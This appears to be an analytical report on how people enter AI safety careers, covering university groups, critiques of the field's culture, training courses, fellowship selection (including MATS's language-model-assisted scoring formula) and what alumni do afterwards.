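Three of the nine had been students at Harvard, which fits the 2020 finding about a few university groups. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, arrived before Harvard had a formal AI safety group and joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall. Older students kept pressing him to apply for things. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by the formal organization that came later, went on its retreat and met Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research. He applied to MATS, did the program at Redwood and stayed there. He thinks that "talking to Buck in a hot tub once" probably got him his current job.

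There are fewer such histories from governance. Catherine Brewer found 80,000 Hours through a web search before university, then made friends in Oxford's effective altruism group who cared about AI safety, and argued with them about it. One member suggested applying to the fellowship now called ERA. Brewer went on to a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI and then a job at Open Philanthropy. Brewer guesses that the Oxford group brought all this forward by perhaps six months, which is one of the few estimates of how much a group mattered. Some of the others claim much more "counterfactual" importance for their groups.

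All nine first encountered these ideas by 2022 or very soon after. The grantmaker has the impression that newcomers now more often discover AI safety directly, rather than through effective altruism. That seems likely because AI has become major news, but no count supports this.

The delay between interest and research matters more than it used to. In an exchange about short timelines, one reader of the post guessed that half the people who start seriously studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' own research ability. The grantmaker replied that many people, including some university students, go from first getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year. If that is right, Hobbhahn's seven years would be a poor guide to how long it takes now, although they included three degrees and most of a fourth.

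### A shared culture and its critics

Ahmed and colleagues, writing as outsiders, describe much the same route. Their study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on web forums, decides to work on the risks of AI and takes a job at a company building language models. Wu's history is quite similar. The funder and its critics largely agree about how people enter the field but disagree about whether the process is healthy.

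The study calls the field an "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines four of the group's activities: forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Each can draw in newcomers. Someone with no degree or supervisor can publish on a forum and get comments from people who work in the field. Prize competitions offer money for work on a question that someone in the community has chosen.

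In an interview on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed explained how career advice leads people into AI safety. 80,000 Hours judges a problem by how important it is, how tractable it is and how few people work on it. AI safety looked excellent by that test because almost nobody was working on it, and the organisation's job board pointed readers to openings at places such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed noticed that most people who entered the field had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and that they had read the same few books. She found most of her interviewees earnest, though not all of them considered themselves effective altruists. She had also met people who wore effective altruism merchandise but said they just liked the community.

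Established academics could also enter the field through grants. Ahmed describes computer science professors who took money from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). The grant bought them out of a semester's teaching so that they could do research. She says they saw it as just another grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it.

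She criticises what this culture does to people's judgement. Researchers build quickly on forum posts that no one has peer-reviewed, and take what suits them from philosophy and geopolitics. Much of the work is unpaid, and she thinks people put up with this because the community tells them they may be the ones who save the future. She would like interviewers to ask the community's leading figures what the world stands to lose if they are wrong. She also points out that the argument that the subject is neglected has weakened now that so much money goes into it. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, goes further in the same interview. He describes a deliberate funnel that pulls scientists and policy people into one ideology, and says that non-profits tied to it spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress, which leaves less room for other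 views.

How far this applies to the whole field depends on the sample. Ahmed says that her team began with the grantees of the FTX Future Fund, an effective altruist fund, so finding effective altruism was to be expected. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) instead searched databases of academic papers for AI research that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, and ended up with 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, for example how to stop a classifier from failing when some of its training labels are wrong. They conclude that much safety research continues older engineering traditions and owes little to worries about extinction.

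Their review leaves out the forums, as they acknowledge. It doesn't contradict Ahmed's study, because it covers the part of the field her team didn't examine. A doctoral student who joins an ordinary robustness group may never read *Superintelligence* or speak to 80,000 Hours, and neither of the funder's surveys would probably include that student.

Other replies accept a good part of the criticism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) agrees that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that a closed group may end up with only one way of thinking. It criticizes Ahmed and colleagues for setting no minimum standards for research, and proposes a code that would require researchers to share the material behind their claims so that outsiders can check them. The code might well improve the papers, but it would do little to change who gets drawn into the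 field, or how. People in the field interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) made similar complaints, naming too little independent thought as one of the mistakes. The interviewer chose people partly for the variety of their opinions, and nobody at MIRI was available, so the interviews don't show how common these views are in the field.

### Student research and internships

Newcomers get their first practice at research in several ways. The table gives the usual pattern for each, but individual programmes change their terms from year to year.

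| First step | Who enters | What they do and produce | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research | Students with a willing researcher nearby | Part of an older researcher's project; sometimes a share in a paper | A semester or more, part-time |
| Internship | Students and recent graduates, some doctoral students | A project with a mentor at a lab or institute; often a paper | A few months |
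| Coding course | People who can already program | Exercises in building and examining models; working code | Three to five weeks full-time, or about three months part-time |
| Remote project | Students and people with jobs, in any country | A small project under a mentor, often in a team; a report or paper | About three months, part-time |
| Independent grant | People with a research plan of their own | Their own research; forum posts and papers | Several months to a year |
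| Move from another career | Software engineers, scientists, academics | Any of the above, or a job straight away | No fixed length |

Undergraduate research depends heavily on who is nearby. Max Nadeau had believed since high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but he did not know that anyone worked on making it go well. At Harvard he got to know Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, and learned practical machine learning through him. He says that finding people who already had a way of thinking about the problem made a big difference. A student with the same interest at a university without a safety researcher would have had to look for such people elsewhere, probably online.

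Internships are the older route. The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley (CHAI), where Alex Turner was an intern, pairs each intern with a mentor for a research project. Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, did the last of his three internships at CHAI. He had finished his degree at Cambridge in 2020, when the pandemic made a master's unattractive. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but decided to spend a year finding out whether safety research suited him.

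By his own account, little of that year's research was worth much. His theoretical work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was "kind of useless" in its effect on the world. The Berkeley internship was remote, with an eight-hour time difference, and didn't suit him. His DeepMind internship wasn't especially useful to anyone else either, but he learned real skills there and saw for the first time what the career would look like. Anthropic then offered him a job, and he found interpretability suited him very well.

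Nanda values the year mainly for what it taught him about the field and his own options. If that is typical, judging internships by the number of papers they produce would undervalue them, since their main benefit is helping people decide what to do next. They could also decide to leave research. Rachel Weinberg, another of the nine, took a semester off to study AI safety, concluded that she didn't want to do research, and later founded a conference on AI.

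### Coding courses

A recent graduate in mathematics or physics may understand the arguments about AI risk but be unable to train a model. Redwood Research started its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) to close this gap, and later ran a second course, REMIX, on interpretability. Nadeau met someone at a workshop in California in 2022 who offered him a job as a teaching assistant at MLAB, with three weeks to learn the material. He had expected to stay for three days but stayed for six weeks. He then took a semester off for an internship at Redwood. Wu took REMIX and then applied for an internship at Redwood.

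Redwood evidently used the courses to meet potential staff as well as to teach. It is therefore hard to say how much the course itself helped Nadeau, since six weeks in the same building as his future employer might have been enough to get him hired.

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) now runs the best-documented course of this kind, at a shared office for safety researchers in London. It lasts five weeks, and people who already know the basics of neural networks can skip the first. ARENA says the course is for people who want to become research engineers or independent researchers. Applicants take a coding test and then an interview, so complete beginners don't get in. ARENA has paid for participants' travel, food and accommodation.

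| ARENA course | Dates | In-person participants | Average enjoyment, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | September–October 2025 | 27 | 8.9 |
| 7.0 | January–February 2026 | 29 | 9.7 |
| 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 26 | 8.8 |

The figures come from ARENA's reports on each course. The latest, on ARENA 8.0, assesses the course against four aims: finding strong participants, teaching them machine learning for safety work, introducing them to the existing community, and helping them move into the field faster. Only the second is about technical skill. The third resembles what Nadeau and Wu got from Redwood, and an online textbook couldn't provide it.

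Enjoyment is a weak measure of any of the four, because people who have won a free place in London with about 25 others who share their interests will probably have a good time whether or not they learn much. The ratings do vary, though. ARENA called its 7.0 course arguably the most successful of the grant period, and the next course scored almost a full point lower.

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200. If that paid for three courses of about 27 people each, it comes to roughly £10,000 per participant, which is a lot for five weeks but far less than a doctorate costs.

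Five weeks abroad also rules out many people with jobs or children. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes an alternative, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), which teaches part-time over 14 weeks. Its organisers designed it for professionals and students who can't interrupt their work or studies or leave their families for months. They argue that the field loses many skilled engineers for this reason. This claim is plausible but hard to test with surveys that cover only people who were able to attend.

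### Remote projects and independent grants

Remote projects disrupt people's lives even less. SPAR, a mentorship programme run by the non-profit Kairos, matches newcomers with experienced researchers for part-time work from home. AI Safety Camp has moved online since its first meeting, and its teams work on a project for about three months. The project lead typically proposes the question and chooses the team. Participants can therefore try research without having their own idea or giving up a salary.

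Online programmes offer less personal contact. In the published histories, people mostly remember meeting someone, whether at a retreat, in a shared office or in a hot tub. The grantmaker suspects that in-person events lead people to seriously consider a career change they had previously treated as an abstract question. A reader who runs online programmes noticed the same pattern and wondered how to reproduce it online. The grantmaker nevertheless sees "massive amounts of evidence" that SPAR, university groups and workshops for young people all work. The nine histories offer plenty of support for the groups and workshops, but none of the summaries mentions SPAR, which only started in 2023.

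An independent grant suits people who have a question and want time to work on it. The applicant writes a proposal, and a fund such as the Long-Term Future Fund pays living costs for some months. Hobbhahn says his grant left him with "no excuse anymore". He had worried about whether safety research was financially responsible and offered a stable career, and both worries shrank once someone was willing to fund him.

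But Hobbhahn was a doctoral student in machine learning at the time, with several years of training, and John Wentworth, the former data scientist in the Nonlinear interviews, had attended MIRI's summer programme before he got his grant. Both had also met people who could tell them when an idea was bad, so their success is weak evidence that a grant by itself would turn an untrained enthusiast into a researcher. Grants also support people in governance. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker who has worked on AI policy, credits a career development grant and a fellowship with starting his career, but says he would probably have entered the field anyway, only more slowly.

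### Moving from another career

People who come from software or another science often need less of this preparation. An engineer who has spent years running large systems can be useful to a research team almost at once, and someone with a doctorate in physics already knows how to complete a long project. They usually lack contacts in the field and knowledge of which safety questions are open. Kidd got both from a reading course and the MATS pilot while he was finishing his physics doctorate. The professors in Ahmed's account needed only a semester without teaching.

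The move is harder to justify for someone whose work is already valuable. One reader of the funder's post had met dozens of people with long experience in fields such as public health who seemed to feel pressured to work on AI, whatever their skills or interests. Another reader replied that AI safety also needs managers, recruiters and policy staff, and that capable people often stay away because they underrate themselves. Kairos has tried to address both problems in its decision emails to applicants. It nudges people who might do more good elsewhere to consider other options, and tries to stop the rest from reading too much into a rejection.

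## How fellowship programmes choose among applicants

Full-time fellowships are much harder to get into than the remote projects many newcomers start with. SPAR, a part-time mentorship programme, accepted about 18% of applicants for its autumn 2025 round, according to yeedrag, a pseudonymous blogger who applied to seven programmes. Most fellowships that pay people to do research for several months accept a few percent of applicants. The table gives the 2026 terms of six of them.

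| Programme | Length | Pay | Place | Size | Stated entry requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total, plus housing and meals | Berkeley or London, some remote | 120 | Aged 18 or over, any background |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Berkeley or London, or remote in three countries | Over 200 since early 2025 | Right to work in the US, UK or Canada; no doctorate, papers or machine learning experience needed |
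| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | About 21 weeks | $3,850 a week | Berkeley or remote | Not stated | Research ability ahead of credentials; references |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Berkeley, with a London hub | Not stated | Python and basic machine learning for empirical work; familiarity with catastrophic AI risk for governance |
| ERA | A winter and a summer cohort | Paid | Cambridge, England | 26 and 24 | Two references after the first round |
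| Pivotal | 9 weeks | Paid | London | About 25 a cohort | Interest in a research or policy career in AI safety |

MATS (2026) gives the terms for its summer cohort, and MATS's *Summer 2026* gives the size of the cohort, which is the largest so far. Pay at the labs is less certain. OpenAI announced a stipend but did not state the amount, and the figure in the table comes from Scholars World, a website that reposts scholarship notices. *AI Safety Fellow*, an AI-written listing on an effective altruism website, gives the same weekly figure for Anthropic's programme. If both figures are right, the labs pay about three times as much per week as MATS did in the summer, although MATS also covered living costs. MATS has since raised its stipend to $6,400 a month for the cohort that starts in January 2027.

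Fellows also get money for computing. Anthropic budgets about $15,000 a month for each fellow. The *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, run by Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, offers up to the same amount. MATS gave its summer fellows $12,000 for the whole twelve weeks.

Fellowship programmes hope for applicants who well exceed the stated minimum requirements. MATS describes machine learning experience as helpful but optional, yet its ideal applicant has done technical research, generally at postgraduate level, or has a background in policy. It also wants applicants to know the field about as well as someone who has finished an introductory course run by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. Constellation doesn't require experience in AI safety for its *Astra Fellowship*, but it expects the strongest applicants to the *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* to have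 "deep familiarity with catastrophic risks from AI".

Immigration rules matter more than any of this for some applicants. Anthropic's programme does not sponsor visas, according to the listing. MATS, Astra and OpenAI all support the American J-1 exchange visa, and about half of MATS fellows come from outside the United States.

Governance research has its own fellowships, such as the one Catherine Brewer attended at the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the field's hiring needs, counts 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work and guesses that several hundred people finish them each year.

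### Acceptance rates and places

MATS admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, the first time anyone could apply. In summer 2025 it admitted 4.3% of everyone who submitted the first form, and about 7% of those who completed every stage. Pivotal says it typically accepts around 3% of applicants. Yeedrag reports hearsay that ERA made offers to about 1%.

Acceptance rates seem to have changed less recently. One organiser's rough guess is that they have stayed about constant across the field for two years because the number of places grew along with the number of applicants. Pivotal, for example, went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. The MATS figures fit this guess reasonably well. MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants for summer 2026, which is between its two figures for 2025. It has also added an autumn cohort, so it now runs three fellowships a year. No other programme has published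 rates over a long enough period to check the guess properly.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, roughly twice as many as McAleese counted working in the whole field in 2025. The review gives no method for this estimate. The programmes in the table seem to account for only several hundred of them, so the rest probably come from smaller, shorter or part-time programmes.

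The review also says that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, which makes them more selective than Ivy League universities. The comparison is a bit misleading, because one programme's acceptance rate can understate the chance of getting into at least one of several. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same five fellowships, each with 30 places. Each fellowship accepts 3%, but 150 people (15%) get a place somewhere if nobody takes two. Yeedrag applied to seven programmes, spent about 60 hours on the applications and received offers from SPAR, ERA and Astra.

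Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. The review suggests that organisers of governance fellowships may not find enough applicants who meet their basic requirements. It also suggests that programmes probably lose good people more or less at random, because staff with thousands of applications can spend little time on each. It proposes that programmes pass on the names of strong applicants they couldn't take, or let those applicants skip the first round at other programmes.

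Low acceptance rates are weak evidence that fellows are getting better. Some people in the field think the typical MATS fellow has become weaker as cohorts have grown, and complain that many fellows can't explain why AI might threaten human survival. They argue that a prestigious route to well-paid jobs attracts people who mainly want the jobs and who learn to look like what the selectors want. People at MATS reply that technical ability has risen and that most mentors now care chiefly about running experiments well. The two sides partly want different things from a fellow. MATS found that mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten over the four cohorts from summer 2024 to the last one before summer 2026, which doesn't support either side.

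### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

Those ratings come from a set of 31 short analyses that also supplied some of the earlier figures on applicants' degrees. The set is the most detailed public account of how an AI safety fellowship selects people. It was published on a web page dated 10 May 2026, with no author's name. Whoever made it had MATS's internal records and wanted to improve the next round of selection. They evidently used an AI coding tool for part of the work, because the technical notes mention "project memory" and a file called CLAUDE.md, where users of Anthropic's coding tool keep standing instructions. The tables are more trustworthy than the written conclusions, which contradict them in several places.

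MATS's official pages confirm the outline of the unsigned analysis. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, they describe a general application, central evaluations, a review by mentors and a final matching based on both sides' preferences. The numbers of offers and fellows also roughly agree. But the unsigned analysis is the only source for the formula and for the claim that a language model scores applicants.

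Before summer 2026, each MATS "stream" (a research group led by one or more mentors) largely reviewed its own applicants. The summer 2026 round was the first with a central review, and MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the number of applicants left after each step.

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a language model's screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
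| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Drew interest from at least one stream, usually a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Applicants first filled in a form about their background and motivation, which took most people an hour or two, and picked one or more research tracks. A language model then removed the 212 people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It also compared applicants with descriptions of the streams and recommended whether to advance or reject them for each one.

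MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compared 9,143 of these recommendations with the mentors' decisions. Mentors put the applicant on their list in 257 cases, and the model had recommended 251 of them, or 97.7%. But the model recommended advancing 91% of all pairings, so picking the same share at random would have caught about 91% of the mentors' choices.

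Mentors were more likely to list applicants whom the model recommended to them. They listed 6% of those it recommended strongly, 2% of those it recommended weakly and under 1% of those it advised against. But the mentors could see the recommendations, so some of the agreement may come from mentors following the model.

In the second stage, a language model scored each applicant's materials against written criteria and combined the scores into one number. This stage removed 1,187 of the 1,991 people, more than any other. Pages of the analysis differ on how many went forward, with about the top 600 in the standard description and 804 in the detailed count. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* puts 1,059 people at the mentor stage, apparently everyone who had applied to at least one stream.

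MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes side routes for people whose scores were too low, which explain part of the gap. Fourteen people got through because they were in the top tenth on a coding test, and mentors listed five of them. Another 133 went forward because they seemed to suit a particular stream, and mentors listed 22. Mentors evidently don't need the score for people they have already worked with. Of 23 people who had trained with one of the mentors beforehand, 14 failed the central review, but eight of those 14 still ended up on a mentor's list, perhaps through that mentor's separate selection process.

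In the third stage, people applied to an average of about nine streams each. Mentors read the applications, set work tests, held interviews and ranked the people they wanted. Of the 189 on their lists, 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. By the time of the analysis, 108 had accepted. Of those, 37% went to the stream they had ranked first and 61% to one of their top three.

Many of the streams also used a test of research taste, in which applicants judged an imaginary research project. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, mentors listed 47% of the applicants with the highest grade and 12% of those with the lowest. The test grades had almost no correlation with the central score, but both matched the mentors' choices about equally well, so the test seems to measure something the score does not.

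The graders marked another 24 people as cheats for misusing AI tools in the test, but mentors still listed three of them. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* says applicants may not use a language model to write any part of an application unless a task allows it, and MATS may disqualify those who do.

### The score for empirical research

About three-quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models. The score for this track combines five marks:

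Technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning + 0.30 × software + 0.20 × mathematics

Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's research was directly related to the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it was distant. Two hypothetical applicants, marked out of 100, illustrate the formula. A is a physicist with excellent papers on an unrelated subject, and B has a more modest record in machine learning safety.

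| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 90 | 70 |
| Relevance | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Research skills × relevance | 54 | 70 |
| Machine learning | 60 | 75 |
| Software | 60 | 80 |
| Mathematics | 95 | 60 |
| Technical execution | 67 | 73.5 |
| Soft skills | 70 | 70 |
| **Score** | **61** | **71** |

Applicant A scores 27 for research, 23.5 for technical execution and 10.5 for soft skills, for a total of 61. Applicant B scores 35, 25.7 and 10.5, for a total of 71. A's mark of 95 in mathematics hardly helps, because mathematics is a fifth of technical execution and so only 7% of the total.

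Most of the difference comes from relevance. If the language model had classed A's field as adjacent, A would have scored 72 and finished just ahead of B. If it had ignored relevance, A would have scored 79. For applicants from other sciences, the judgement of how close their field is to AI safety can therefore matter more than anything else in the application.

The real scores run from 0 to 4, according to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* On that scale, A would score about 2.4 and B about 2.8. Empirical applicants at the mentor stage averaged 2.46, so A might well have reached the mentors too.

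MATS's staff chose the weights by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* estimated which weights would best have predicted the mentors' choices among 480 applicants who had reached them, 65 of whom made a mentor's list. The best fit was 57% for research skills, 23% for mathematics, 15% for software, 5% for soft skills and 0% for machine learning. With these weights, A would have scored 65 and B 69, narrowing the gap between them from ten points to four.

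The analysis compares the versions by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen selected person above a randomly chosen unselected one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The original weights had an AUC of 0.67 and the fitted weights 0.71, a difference that could be due to chance. Weighting all five marks equally also gave 0.67. MATS could therefore have used a plain average, after adjusting for relevance, and agreed with its mentors as often as it did with the original weights.

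Mentors may still consider machine learning skill despite the zero for it. Most people in the sample had already passed a review that rewarded this skill, and those who have it tend to be good at software too, so the two are hard to separate.

The score's AUC was 0.82 across all empirical applicants, but that figure is partly circular because mentors rarely saw the people the score had screened out. Among applicants who reached the mentors, the AUC was 0.68, so the score helped but left a lot for the mentors to decide. These figures don't measure whether the score also predicts how well fellows do afterwards.

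MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* is wrong to recommend a strict cut-off. It concludes that people in the bottom 30–40% of scores at the mentor stage had no real chance and that MATS could safely drop them. But its table shows that mentors listed 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the next and 30% of the third. These were 32 of the roughly 130 people whom mentors listed in this sample, so the cut-off would have removed about a quarter of the people they wanted. Some of the lowest scores are close to zero, which suggests missing marks or people who got through on another track.

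Mentors in different areas also favoured different skills. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* found that mathematics was the best predictor for interpretability streams, followed by research skills. Mentors of streams on controlling and overseeing AI systems favoured software and soft skills. For streams that test models for dangerous capabilities, machine learning was the strongest positive predictor, and people with higher marks for soft skills did slightly worse. These patterns are rough because mentors in each group of streams had listed only 41 to 60 people. If the mathematics pattern is real, applicant A would appeal to an interpretability mentor more than a score of 61 suggests.

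Governance applicants faced a different version of the rubric. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* explains that this version replaced technical execution with analytical communication, and adjusted research skills separately for relevance to policy and to technical work. The table gives the results by track. Its rows overlap because applicants could choose several tracks.

| Track | Applied | Reached the mentors | Offers | Offers as a share of applicants |
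|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 6 | 2.2% |

Policy applicants were more likely than empirical applicants to reach the mentors (45% against 38%), but those who did were far less likely to get an offer. Either the central criteria were more lenient for policy applicants, or policy mentors had fewer places to fill.

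### References and earlier contact with the field

Applicants could name two referees. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* grouped the referees by employer and compared how often mentors listed applicants with each type of referee.

| Referee's employer | Applicants with such a referee | Listed, with | Listed, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
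| University, in AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| AI company | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Company outside AI | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

Having a referee at an AI safety organisation is associated with by far the largest difference. But applicants with such a referee have usually worked with that person, and may have learned relevant skills or produced a paper there, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reference from that of the experience. Among empirical applicants who had reached the mentors, having such a referee had an AUC of only 0.57, so it helped little in choosing between people who were already strong.

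Programmes may still give an advantage to people who know the right referees. Constellation encourages Astra applicants to name at least one referee from its network if they can, which is much easier for someone who has interned in Berkeley than for a software engineer in Lagos.

MATS also asked about earlier involvement in AI safety, such as courses, research programmes and jobs. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number of kinds of involvement predicted ranking almost no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53. How long a person had been involved predicted it slightly better, with an AUC of 0.60 among the 1,235 people who gave a usable answer. Neither measure distinguishes a year of serious research from a year of occasional reading. A fault in the form swapped two sets of follow-up questions, so the analysis couldn't compare particular courses. People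 who had applied to MATS before did better than first-time applicants, mostly because they got through the early stages more often.

Applicants' opinions about AI risks predicted the outcome better than either measure of involvement. Applicants ranked a list of risks, and MATS gave them up to 100 points for how closely their order matched its reference ranking. Mentors listed 15.1% of the fifth of applicants with the highest scores and 3.8% of the fifth with the lowest. Much of this difference arose before mentors saw any applicants, because those with low scores were less likely to reach that stage.

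The question is meant to find out whether applicants want to work on AI safety for what MATS considers the right reasons, and the analysis describes it as a cheap and effective screen. It probably identifies people who have thought about the subject. Applicants who have read what the organisers have read also have an advantage, and a well-informed applicant who thinks the organisers have the wrong priorities would lose points. Ahmed's complaint that the field draws in people who have read the same few books applies fairly directly here, although MATS could answer that a programme with a specific purpose is entitled to look for people who share that purpose.

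### How other programmes test applicants

The other fellowships use similar tools in different proportions. Astra's empirical applicants go through an initial screening, a coding test and reference check, work tests and an interview. Yeedrag also had a five-hour assessment in which applicants received a research topic, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and prepared a half-hour presentation. This assessment is closer to the job than any of the marks in the MATS formula, but it takes applicants most of a day. Astra's governance stream replaces the coding test with tasks or writing samples chosen by the mentors.

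ERA relied more on conversation. After a written application, yeedrag had 30 seconds to prepare a five-minute recorded answer to a question, and then had an hour-long interview that required a solid grasp of the arguments about AI risk. The process took three and a half hours, compared with 22 for MATS. Pivotal has shortened its main form so that it takes most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. Shortlisted applicants then have a video interview, a task from the mentor and a personal interview.

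MATS has changed its selection process since the summer. Applicants for the January 2027 cohort took a 20-minute reasoning test with the first form, and those on the empirical track had to take tests of research taste or coding before they could apply to streams. The May analysis had recommended giving less weight to the previous coding test, but the new coding assessment takes three to five hours.

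A high score on a coding test does not guarantee an offer. Yeedrag scored the maximum of 600 on the MATS test, and a mentor they hadn't applied to invited them to a work test, but they received no offer. They knew people who had got in with 480 or 500. Astra reused the same coding score and references, and accepted Yeedrag.

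## What fellows do afterwards

Most fellows seem to stay in AI safety for at least a few years afterwards. Published estimates vary from about 60% to about 80%, partly because some count only full-time work. Most of the evidence comes from MATS, which seems to have followed up its alumni more often than the other fellowships.

### Jobs, doctorates and independent research

Of the 72 alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Control researchers design safeguards that should work even if a model tries to get around them.

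The respondents' own descriptions were more varied than these categories suggest. One was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford and still working on research from the fellowship. Another was doing an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp. A postdoctoral researcher worked on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Some were considering moving from technical research into government or policy.

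Independent research also isn't always a first choice. One respondent had spent years applying for any AI safety job that fitted their constraints, and had found living on short grants too stressful. Since the fellowship, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If the same share of those who gave no details had also accepted one, the total would be about 25 people. Among alumni, 39% said job recommendations would be useful and 46% wanted more connections to research collaborators.

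The next step could be hard even for fellows whom MATS had selected twice, a smaller follow-up shows. After the main programme, fellows can apply for an extension to finish their research. MATS reports that mentors in the winter 2023–24 cohort generally supported this, giving the average fellow 8.1 out of ten when asked whether that person should get support to continue. For the April to July 2024 extension, applicants needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, and MATS accepted 36 of 50.

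About five months after the extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of the 36. Eleven (61%) were working full time on AI safety and four (22%) were doing some safety-related work. The other three (17%) had no paid position, in academia or elsewhere.

MATS also sorted the same 18 people by occupation. Six were doing independent research, four were working on doctorates and only one was at a technical safety organisation. Elsewhere, the report gives a higher figure, about 17%, for those who had found work at established organisations, perhaps because it includes employers outside AI safety. On either count, more fellows were doing independent research than working at an established organisation, although almost all the fellows who answered a survey at the end of the extension had named such a job as their first or second choice.

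MATS saw the three unemployed fellows as a partial failure in how it prepared fellows to leave the programme. It thought some had no backup plan, while others lacked technical skills or struggled to move from supervised research to industry. It also acknowledged that there were more researchers than positions. With only 18 people, the true unemployment rate could easily have been half or twice the observed rate.

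### The claim that 80% work in AI safety

The best-known figure on fellows' careers comes from MATS, which wrote in a 2025 call for applications to its ninth cohort that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. The call didn't define that work or give the number of alumni MATS had traced.

The 80% figure may come from a search that MATS had mentioned a year earlier. Replying to a reader of the 2024 report, MATS said it was looking up where each former fellow had ended up, because the survey data were incomplete and the information was usually public. If the figure comes from that search, it probably covers many people who never answered a survey, and it is mildly reassuring that it is close to the earlier 78%.

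The wording has changed several times since. In its call for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in the field, but left out the condition that they had graduated before 2025. In its autumn call, MATS restored the condition. It matters because recent fellows are more likely to be looking for work or still in an extension.

MATS's newest figure is lower. In its August 2026 call for the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS put the share at 75% of alumni who had graduated before 2026. The programme's home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, also gives 75% of alumni, but without a date.

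The share may have fallen from 80% to 75% because the newer figure also covers people who finished in 2025, rather than because older alumni are leaving the field. MATS reported a total of 446 fellows in its summer 2026 call, and its publication records include 169 people from the two 2025 cohorts, which leaves about 277 from earlier years. If 80% of those 277 still work in AI safety, an overall share of 75% means that about 113 of the 169 newer alumni do, or roughly two-thirds. If the share among older alumni has fallen below 80%, the share among newer ones must be higher than that. The published figures don't show which is the case.

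Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives a similar estimate for the fellowships as a whole. He collected 647 public profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes that he thought could lead directly to a job. He estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits.

This estimate is rougher than the size of the sample suggests. Clay used AI tools to extract the data and then judged for himself who counted as working in AI safety. When a reader asked for his definition, he replied that he had no formal one and had been "eyeballing it a bit". His figure also isn't fully independent of the MATS figure, because a third of his profiles belong to MATS fellows. He could only include people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which for MATS meant 218 people, or about half of those who had taken part by then.

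| Group | People covered | What counted as working in AI safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alumni of MATS's first four programmes, 2024 | 72 who answered a survey | A category the respondent chose: a job or internship in alignment or control, or independent research | 78% |
| Fellows in MATS's spring 2024 extension, about five months later | 18 of 36 | Full-time work on AI safety, or any safety-related work | 61%, or 83% |
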